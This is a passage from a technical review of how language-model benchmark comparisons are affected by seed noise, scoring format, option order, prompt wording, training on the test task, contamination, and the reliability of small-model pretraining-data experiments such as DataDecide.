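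Outside the four benchmarks, the spread between seeds depends heavily on the test. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) ran LoRA with three seeds. Scores stayed within 0.4 points of each other on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but ranged from 62.0% to 66.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about half that size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on two older collections of language tests. Scores on COPA had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of 3.6 points. COPA has only 100 test questions in the version that Madaan and colleagues used.

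In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They ran the same LoRA recipe with three seeds, and the model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-item test. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

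The drop doesn't look like ordinary item-by-item noise. The score averages three kinds of task, and most of the drop came from logic questions, where the score fell from about 55% to 36%. In the bad run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Evaluation programs usually score HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, which rules out this kind of failure. The 7.7 points are therefore a poor estimate of seed noise on those four benchmarks, but they do show that a bad seed can spoil a fine-tuning run in a way that a single score would not reveal.

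Direct measurements of run-to-run variation on MMLU are scarce. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to organise teams of language-model agents, reports a standard deviation of 0.55 points over three runs, though this is only loosely comparable with the score of a single model. *InstructReplay* (2026), a method for teaching a model new facts without damaging its general behaviour, changed one model's MMLU score by −4.56, −4.56 and −0.35 points in three runs. All three figures are multiples of 1/285, so the test was probably a subset with five questions from each of the 57 subjects. The best and worst runs would then differ by 12 questions. Even so, someone who saw only the third run would think the method barely affected MMLU.

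### Why seed noise and sampling error overlap

Seed noise and the sampling error from a limited set of questions look like separate problems, so it is tempting to add their variances. Doing so counts much of the same noise twice. Suppose two runs use the same recipe, and let uᵢ be the share of all possible runs that answer item i correctly. The two runs disagree on that item with probability 2uᵢ(1 − uᵢ). If items flip independently, the variance of the gap between the runs on a fixed set of N items is

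(1/N²) Σ 2uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) = d/N

where d is the expected disagreement rate. This is exactly the variance that the paired test already uses. When a new seed changes scattered answers, the changes show up as disagreements, and the test allows for them.

The paired test does miss shared movement, where a seed makes a model better or worse on questions in general. Let T be the variance across seeds of a model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If T is the same for both methods, the variance of the gap between one run of each is approximately

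d/N + 2T

Jordan proves that the seed variance measured on a test set is, on average, at least as large as T, the variance between runs in accuracy over the full data distribution. For the fully trained image classifiers, the measured variance was about 20 times T. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test photographs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

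T may also be small for HellaSwag, because Wang's seed comparisons showed no sign that changing the seed shifts results on many questions together. On Natural Questions, some seeds seemed to produce better models. Wang also warns against estimating training noise only from how often individual questions flip between right and wrong, because that calculation assumes a seed affects each question independently.

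More runs reduce both kinds of seed noise but don't add new questions, and more questions can't make up for too few runs. In the StrategyQA experiment, a LoRA variant called PivotLoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 5.39 points with each of two seeds and tied with the third. A paired test on the pooled answers gave a p-value of 0.004, but it treated the three answers to each question as if they came from separate questions. A t-test on the three differences between runs gives a p-value of about 0.18. PivotLoRA may well be better, but three runs are too few to establish it.

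### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed per method depends on the seed standard deviation s and the true difference Δ that researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it is

k = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/Δ)²

With the values from Madaan and colleagues, this gives roughly:

| Benchmark | Runs per method to detect 1 point | Runs per method to detect 0.5 points |
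|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 3 | 11 |
| MMLU (near chance) | 5 | 20 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10 | 40 |

These counts account only for seed noise on a fixed set of questions. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, which soon becomes impractical. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with a 90% chance of detection and found that they would need about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect one half that size.

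The formula also assumes that s is known. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. For the Greek model, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Researchers who estimate s from three runs of each method should replace 1.96 with 2.78 in the significance threshold. If the estimate were 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, the threshold would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

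Using the same seeds for both methods may reduce the noise, but only if a seed that helps one method also helps the other. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), changing the fine-tuning seed raised the average scores of three models by 0.37 to 0.58 points. These increases were larger than any gap between the models, but the same model still scored highest. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 shared seeds, seeds that helped one method tended to hurt the other. The correlation between the two methods' scores was −0.36, so pairing the runs made the comparison less precise.

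Data selection papers differ in how often they repeat a training run. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), which includes MMLU among its tests, reports averages over five seeds. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports one training run for each of its main models, plus a check of the variation using three runs of two models on a single dataset.

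When a study's baseline is trained on a random subset of the data, its score also depends on which subset is drawn. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured this effect in pretraining by redrawing the subset while keeping the training seed fixed. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the average benchmark score was 0.26 points across subsets and 0.41 across training seeds. For models with 3.33 billion parameters, it was 0.45 across subsets and 0.09 across seeds. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the larger source of variation may have changed by chance. But a team that retrained its baseline on one fixed subset would miss the variation between subsets, however many seeds it used.

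## Experiments that change only the prompt or the scoring rule

These experiments keep the trained model fixed and change only the scoring rule, the order of the options, the wording of the prompt or the number of solved examples in it. Some of these changes move scores by more than ten points, far more than retraining with a new seed usually does. Testing two fine-tuned copies of a model in the same way removes much of this variation, but some remains because their training data may have prepared them differently for that kind of test.

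### Two scores for the same MMLU questions

Madaan and colleagues scored their ten 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU in both common formats. After 210 billion training tokens, the models averaged 25.9% under letter scoring, close to chance, and 37.5% under full-answer scoring. The models had learned something about the subjects, but letter scoring, the usual format, reflected almost none of it.

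A 13-billion-parameter model that the same team trained for longer also started near chance, but its letter score jumped around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its full-answer score. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern around 400 billion tokens in OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Strong models do much better with letters. Llama 3 70B scores 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with full answers on MMLU, and 93.7% and 69.0% on ARC-Challenge.

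To answer by letter, a model has to favour the right option and also link that option to its letter. A simple formula shows how the two skills combine. Let k be the share of questions whose answer the model knows, and r the share of those for which it can find the right letter. If it guesses on all the others, its accuracy is

kr + (1 − kr)/4

| Knows the answer (k) | Finds the letter (r) | Letter score |
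|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 44.4% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 90% | 52% |
| 44.4% | 90% | 55% |
| 40% | 100% | 55% |

In the first two rows, one model has more knowledge than the other, but the test can't detect the difference. In the last two, the score rises from 52% to 55%, but that alone doesn't show whether the model has gained knowledge or become better at answering with letters.

Full-answer scoring doesn't require the second skill, and it is also less noisy for small models. With it, the standard deviation between seeds on MMLU fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points, and scores rose much more steadily during training. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend it for pretraining experiments. They also report that the two formats correlate at 0.92 across 70 models, but those models vary greatly in size, so the correlation is weak evidence that the formats agree on two similar models.

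For stronger models, full-answer scoring can hide real differences. Gu and colleagues compared published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, all obtained with 25 solved examples. Scoring full answers gave 59.4% and 60.2%, a gap that could easily be noise, while scoring answer letters gave 67.6% and 78.6%.

Letting the model write out its answer can change the result again. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when a program compared probabilities and 45.7% when the model wrote its answers. Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%, so Gemma-4 led by a wide margin under the first rule and Qwen3.6 under the second. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while written answers are standard after fine-tuning. A base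 model's published score may therefore not be comparable with that of its fine-tuned version.

### The order of the options

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, moved each question's answer options through every position and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. They used 1,140 MMLU questions and the full ARC-Challenge test set.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU choices that changed | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge choices that changed |
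|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

These rates count every question whose answer changes anywhere among four orderings, so they are higher than the rate of disagreement between any two. Many of the changes also cancel out in the total score, as they do between seeds. But two fine-tuned copies can easily disagree on a question whose answer depends on the order, and each disagreement adds noise to the comparison.

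Some of the instability comes from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama's accuracy on MMLU depended on which letter was correct, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the four positions. Asking it to reason before answering reduced this to 0.8 points and raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. Its choice still changed on 53.3% of the questions, so reducing the letter preference didn't make individual answers stable. Averaging each question's score over all four orderings would reduce the noise but take four times as much compute. Full-answer scoring avoids the problem because the prompt never lists the options together.

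### Rewording, typos and stray characters

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested models on ARC-Challenge with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. When a program compared the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing would give 25%, so the lowest results probably reflect a mismatch between the template and the scoring program.

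Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of scoring. Their human check supports this, since Gemma's answers to 43 of 50 ARC-Challenge questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them. The remaining variation still matters when the gap between models is small. Even with a language model as judge, the scores of the four open models had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points across templates.

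*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Stray characters before and after the prompt | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
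| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In *Brittlebench*, rewording lowered scores by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. The large drops came from typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. Two fine-tuned copies of a model normally get identical prompts, so prompt changes don't directly explain a gap between their scores. But typos could matter on HellaSwag, where Chizhov and colleagues found language errors in about 40% of the contexts. Fine-tuning data that made a model more tolerant of bad spelling might raise its score there.

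Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any swap, even between two nearly tied models, so it doesn't mean that large differences often reversed. The rankings were more stable when the prompt included solved examples. Averaging over many prompts also makes rankings more stable, as it did in Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU analysis.

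### Solved examples and length normalisation

Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores, which show roughly how much the solved examples and the length correction matter. All the scores below use full-answer scoring.

| Model | 25 examples, score per character | No examples, score per character | No examples, corrected for how likely the answer is without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
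| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 45.9% | 48.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.9% | 42.4% | 47.5% |
| MPT-7B | 47.7% | 42.6% | 46.5% |

Scores rise by 5 to 7 points when the prompt goes from no examples to 25, and by 3 to 5 points when the correction changes. The columns come from different organisations, so other differences in set-up may have contributed. Llama 2 7B leads Falcon-7B by 5.2 points in the first column, 3.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

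*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) varied only the scoring rule. A 1-billion-parameter English model scored 71.6% on ARC-Easy with raw log-probabilities, 66.6% with log-probabilities per character, 65.7% with log-probabilities per token, and 61.2% with a correction for the answer's own probability. Its lead over a Spanish model trained on a translation of the same text and tested on translated questions ranged from 4.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the rule.

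In their next experiment, which bears directly on data curation, Janeiro and colleagues translated English training text into Spanish and back. This changed the wording but was meant to preserve the content. Another English model trained on the result scored 2.3 points lower on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag than the one trained on the original text. They then had a language model write up to five alternative phrasings of every option, and scored each option by its most probable phrasing. The gap shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and reversed on HellaSwag, where the model trained on the reworded text scored 1.3 points higher.

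These results suggest that training on a dataset can raise a model's score by a few points because the dataset's style resembles that of the answer options. They don't isolate style completely. The original English corpus has 120 billion tokens and the reworded one has 60 billion, so the two models may not have had equal training. The alternative phrasings may also favour the model trained on the reworded corpus, since language models wrote both that corpus and the phrasings.

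### What OLMES fixes

OLMES, the testing standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, settles these choices in advance so that scores from different teams are comparable:

- **Wording.** Most prompts use "Question:" and "Answer:", while PIQA uses "Goal:". HellaSwag has no such labels under full-answer scoring, because the task is simply to continue a text.
- **Letters.** A space precedes each option's letter. Without it, many models would process the "A" in the list and the "A" after "Answer:" as different tokens.
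- **Examples.** Every prompt contains the same five solved examples for that benchmark. Gu and colleagues chose them by hand, partly to balance the correct letters. A set with four A's might push a model towards A.
- **Length correction.** Each benchmark has one rule. On HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU, the fixed rule cost 0.4 points or less compared with choosing the best rule for each model.
- **Averaging.** The MMLU score gives each of the 57 subjects equal weight, so large subjects don't dominate.

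The OLMES standard uses only 1,000 HellaSwag items, on the grounds that variation from prompts and similar choices would generally outweigh the benefit of using more. This choice suits comparisons of very different models better than comparisons of fine-tuned copies. Once the prompt is fixed, the number of items matters again. If two copies disagree on 6% of the items, a difference must reach 1.5 points to be significant with 1,000 items, but only 0.5 points with the full set.

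The OLMES rule of reporting the higher of the letter and full-answer scores can also mislead when a model is just learning to answer with letters. One checkpoint may be reported by its letter score and the other by its full-answer score, so part of the gap between them comes from the change of format. Reporting both scores for each checkpoint avoids this. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), which builds on OLMES, adds standard errors, the smallest difference a test can detect, and a question-by-question comparison of two checkpoints.

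### Training on the test task

Standard prompts can't make two models equally practised at multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how much this matters in their paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of a test in training, for example by adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text. The term also covers choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

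They compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for it. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average difference between the groups at equal computing power.

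On MMLU, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks. The difference fell to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points.

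A second experiment recreated the advantage by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the same kind of questions and comparing them with the originals. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU, slightly more than the actual newer models' lead. When both groups were then trained further on such questions, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

In one experiment, the gap between older and newer models depended on the format of the test. With the usual full-answer scoring, the two groups did about equally well on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by more than 11 points. Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared under full-answer scoring.

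| Benchmark | Difference with full answers | Difference with letters | Difference with letters after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the differences in the first and last columns is statistically significant. The full-answer results alone would be weak evidence, since that format can hide differences between strong models. The results after equal practice avoid this problem because they use letters. Together with the recreated advantage, they are good evidence that most of the newer models' lead came from skill with the letter format. These are group averages, so some individual models may still have known more.

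Practice also makes the late jump in MMLU scores happen at a smaller training scale. Without practice, the older models' scores rose above chance at about the computing power used to train Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at roughly the level of Pythia 410M, which used about a twentieth as much. Performance on letter-format MMLU still improved abruptly under the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

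### What quiz-like training data can do to a comparison

A data-selection method that favours clear questions with short, definite answers may select many more quiz questions than the random baseline contains. The model trained on that subset may then score higher on MMLU just because it has learned to use the answer letters. In the earlier table, raising r from 90% to 100% added three points with no gain in knowledge, and many reported differences between selection methods are smaller than that. Teams that choose data by benchmark scores may favour quiz questions without intending to.

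The effect should be smaller when the base model already handles answer letters well. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models gained comparatively little from the extra practice. The risk is greatest for small or briefly trained models, which researchers often use to compare datasets because they take little compute to train.

To check whether a gap between two models comes from skill with the multiple-choice format, a researcher can score both models with letters and with full answers. If the gap appears only with letters, skill with the format is a likely explanation, although full-answer scoring may also be missing a real difference. The researcher can instead give both models the same practice on multiple-choice questions and test them again, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend for models with different pretraining data. This requires another training run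 for each model, which adds its own seed noise.

### Is learning the format part of ability?

This skill arguably should count, because a model that knows an answer but can't indicate it is less useful than one that can. People preparing for exams also practise the format. Gu and colleagues consider letter scoring the more realistic test for models that understand it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

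Getting better at using answer letters is a real gain if a team claims that its dataset makes a model better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not if it claims that the model has learned more science or law. The skill may also have limited value outside tests. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple-choice questions are a poor match for how people use language models. A model can also learn the skill later with a small amount of practice, so a dataset's advantage may disappear after the next round of fine-tuning.

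### Contamination

Training data is contaminated when it contains the test items themselves, such as questions from ARC's test split. Fine-tuning on questions from ARC's training split is training on the test task, not contamination. Practice with the format can help on any lettered question, while memorising test items mainly raises the score on those items.

On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only when the options had letters, which suggests that contamination was not the main reason for their lead. If they had memorised the items, they should also have done better in the usual full-answer format, because memorisation would have made the correct answer's text more probable.

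Giving models equal practice before testing doesn't reliably correct for contamination, because a model may still have memorised the answers. Researchers need to search the training data for test items, then remove them from the data or exclude them from the comparison. This is easier for fine-tuned copies of one base model than for unrelated models, because the copies start with the same memorised material. Only the fine-tuning sets need checking, and these are often small enough to search in full. A search for exact matches will miss reworded questions.

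## Experiments that compare pretraining datasets

Some teams choose pretraining data by training a small model on each candidate dataset, assuming that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. A benchmark is useful here if it ranks the small models in the same order as it would rank large models trained on the same datasets. Checking this requires training the large models too, which is expensive.

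### DataDecide

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, pretrained models on 25 datasets in 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The datasets include well-known web collections such as C4 and FineWeb, mixtures of two collections, versions without code or without Reddit, and versions reduced by various quality filters. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU and both parts of ARC, all with full-answer scoring. For the reference ranking, they ordered the datasets by the average accuracy of the three largest models trained on each.

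To measure how well small models predict that ranking, Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that small and large models put in the same order. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41.0% | 62% |
| B | 41.4% | 60% |
| C | 38.0% | 57% |

Datasets A, B and C form three pairs. The small models correctly rank A and B above C but wrongly rank B above A, so their decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. A team relying on them would choose B and lose two points. Ranking the datasets at random would give 50% on average. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs.

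The average scores of 150-million-parameter models on all ten tests put about 80% of the dataset pairs in the correct order. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a curve fitted to several model sizes. None gave better decisions for the same amount of computation, although only extrapolation can predict that one dataset will overtake another.

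The individual tests differed greatly. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings of the datasets even with tiny models. On HellaSwag, decisions about which dataset was better stayed poor until the models passed a certain size, and then improved steadily.

### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues used the same models to investigate why some benchmarks give better decisions than others. They define two quantities:

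signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's final checkpoints / mean of those checkpoints

The scores in the first formula come from models trained with similar amounts of computation, here one model per dataset. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first quantity divided by the second. The two means nearly cancel, so the ratio is roughly the gap between the best and worst datasets' scores, measured in standard deviations of checkpoint noise.

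Across the benchmarks Heineman and colleagues compared, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. The 0.79 is slightly inflated, because they tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that predicted decision accuracy best. But a more ordinary measure, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, worked almost as well.

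The ratios in the next table come from the 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is for 150-million-parameter models predicting the ranking of the larger ones.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 21 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 77 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 33 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 50 |
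| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 80 |

PIQA's ratio of 4.2 describes only the gap between the two most extreme datasets. If the 25 PIQA scores were evenly spaced, neighbouring datasets would be 4.2/24, or 0.18, standard deviations apart. Assuming normally distributed noise, a single comparison would then rank two neighbours correctly about 55% of the time. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 64%.

A model's HellaSwag score hardly changes from one checkpoint to the next, but different datasets produce similar scores. ARC-Challenge scores differ more between datasets but fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint. HellaSwag's decision accuracy is lower than its ratio in the table would suggest. This is probably because the ratio is for 1-billion-parameter models, while the decisions are based on smaller models, whose HellaSwag scores had barely begun to differ between datasets.

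The ratio also depends on which models are compared. Heineman and colleagues had no larger models that differed only in their data, so at those sizes they measured signal on at least eight open models from various developers, all trained with similar amounts of computation.

| Benchmark | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
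| PIQA | 14.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

HellaSwag's ratio falls by almost four-fifths from the smallest size to the largest. The noise shrinks a little, from 0.5% to 0.3% of the mean score, but the gap between the best and worst models shrinks much more, from 18% to 2.8%, because of the ceiling effect. These ratios don't apply directly to fine-tuned copies of one base model, whose scores will usually be much closer together than those of models from different developers.

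### Why another ratio gives HellaSwag 608

Madaan and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, but they divide the average score of their ten 7-billion-parameter models by the standard deviation between seeds. The ratio is 608 for HellaSwag, 199 for PIQA, 52 for MMLU and 46 for ARC-Challenge. A reader who sees only HellaSwag's ratio might conclude that the benchmark can detect extremely small differences between datasets.

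But all ten models were trained on the same data, so the ratio doesn't measure how much scores would differ between datasets. HellaSwag's ratio would still be 608 if every dataset led to the same HellaSwag score. The models scored close to chance on MMLU, yet its ratio is higher than that of ARC-Challenge, where they scored well above chance.

Adding trivial questions to a test also raises the ratio. Suppose models average 70% on 10,000 items, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points between seeds, which gives a ratio of 583. Adding 10,000 items that every model answers correctly raises the average to 85%, halves the standard deviation to 0.06 points, and raises the ratio to 1,417. But two models that scored 70% and 71% now score 85.0% and 85.5%. Their gap has halved along with the noise, so they are as hard to tell apart as before. The ratio used by Heineman and colleagues stays the same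 in this example.

Madaan and colleagues used their ratio mainly to argue for continuous scores, which record probabilities instead of counting right answers. With such a score, HellaSwag's ratio rises to 1,921, but MMLU's also rises, to 348, even though the models were still guessing on MMLU. Continuous scores also improved at least as steadily as accuracy during training on all four benchmarks, which is better evidence for using them.

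### Bits per byte

The continuous score that Heineman and colleagues tested is bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower bits per byte are better. In the earlier example about steam, the correct answer had a natural log-probability of −16.4 and was 41 characters (41 bytes) long. Dividing 16.4 by ln 2 gives 23.7 bits, or 0.58 bits per byte. Raising the log-probability to −12.1, which left accuracy unchanged in that example, would improve the score to 0.43.

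| Benchmark | Ratio with accuracy | Ratio with bits per byte | Decision accuracy with accuracy | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

On HellaSwag, the number of pairs in the wrong order falls from 77 to 14, but the last two columns measure success against different targets. The formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to the small and the large models, so 95.3% is how often small models' bits per byte predict which large model has the better bits per byte, not which one will answer more HellaSwag items correctly.

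Magnusson and colleagues tested that harder prediction. They ranked small models by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, and compared this ranking with the large models' ranking by accuracy. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, the two rankings agreed for more than 80% of pairs when the small models used 0.01% of the large model's computation, roughly what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters.

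PIQA is the exception. Scoring it in bits per byte doubles its signal-to-noise ratio, yet decision accuracy falls by two pairs out of 300. Reducing noise doesn't help if the ranking of the datasets really changes as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such changes, though they found them hard to distinguish from noise.

Some wrong rankings may also come from how teams train the small models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. When datasets were ranked by loss (the average improbability of the next token) on held-out text, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard rates. Very small rates raised it above 0.92 for all three types of small model and also improved the rankings on nearly all the other measures in the study.

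Ai2, the institute behind DataDecide, has since adopted the method. In the March 2026 lecture *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman describes a separate set of tests, scored in bits per byte, for small-scale decisions about the data for Olmo 3, Ai2's open model.

### Does a better probability mean a better model?

Bits per byte is calculated from the correct answer alone, so it can rank models differently than accuracy does. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a log-probability of −10 and the most likely wrong answer −12, while another gives them −8 and −7. The second model has better bits per byte, but only the first picks the correct answer.

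Magnusson and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, and found that this total predicted the ranking of large models about as well as the probability of the correct answer did. They suggest that the total may reflect how much of the test's subject area a model has seen. A dataset full of WikiHow articles could make all four HellaSwag endings more probable without helping a model choose between them. At small scale, scores that compare the correct answer with the wrong ones, such as the margin, predicted the ranking no better than accuracy did. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, accuracy and the margin usually became the better predictors.

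Bits per byte is also a problem when training datasets differ in style, as in Janeiro and colleagues' experiment with reworded training text. It is calculated on only one phrasing of the correct answer, so a model can score worse because it has learned a different style.

How models compare on loss also depends on which text they have to predict. In the same lecture, Heineman compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on the data for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. Training on the newer data made predictions worse on C4, a general web collection, but better on mathematics and code. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text. The average rank correlation with accuracy on six difficult tests was only 0.36. A combination of other statistics, such as how often the model's first choice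 of token matched a worked solution, reached 0.81.

These 18 models had different architectures and training methods, and none of the six tests is among the four benchmarks here. The result is a good reason not to judge finished models by their loss on general text, but it is weaker evidence about bits per byte on correct answers when only the training data differs. Patel and colleagues also tested their statistics on the 25 DataDecide datasets. The statistics ranked the datasets as well as ordinary benchmark scores did, with about 10,000 times less computation, so probabilities can be very informative if researchers choose carefully which tokens to score.

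It is less clear whether the large models should also be judged by probability instead of accuracy. On two mathematics benchmarks, small models' scores barely predicted large models' accuracy, whichever score Magnusson and colleagues used. Decision accuracy rose above 80% when they judged the large models by probability too, but they leave open whether that change is justified. It probably isn't for a team that needs a model to solve problems, unless a separate test shows that higher probabilities lead to more correct solutions.

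*AutoData* (2026) searches automatically for better pretraining data, once to optimise bits per byte on held-out text and once to optimise average accuracy on 22 tests. It reports both scores for every data selection method it finds. It also trains four small models with different seeds on each selected dataset, because a single run at that scale is too noisy.

### Averaging checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues averaged scores over the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models, which should reduce the noise from fluctuations between checkpoints. With accuracy as the score, decision accuracy rose on HellaSwag (71.1% to 72.3%) but fell slightly on MMLU (89.1% to 89.0%), PIQA (72.8% to 72.3%) and ARC-Challenge (82.9% to 82.0%).

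The last result is disappointing, because fluctuation was supposed to be ARC-Challenge's main problem. One explanation is that averaging the checkpoints of one run can't remove an error they all share. Averaging helped much more with the mean score over the study's 30 tests, raising decision accuracy from 62.2% to 77.3%.

Averaging checkpoint scores also helps when a team wants to stop weak runs early. Heineman and colleagues compared rankings partway through training with the final ranking of the same models. At almost every point in training, a running average of checkpoints agreed with the final order more often than a single checkpoint did. Evaluating saved checkpoints takes little compute compared with another training run, so averaging is worth doing even though it barely improves final decisions on these four benchmarks.

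### Choosing subjects and items

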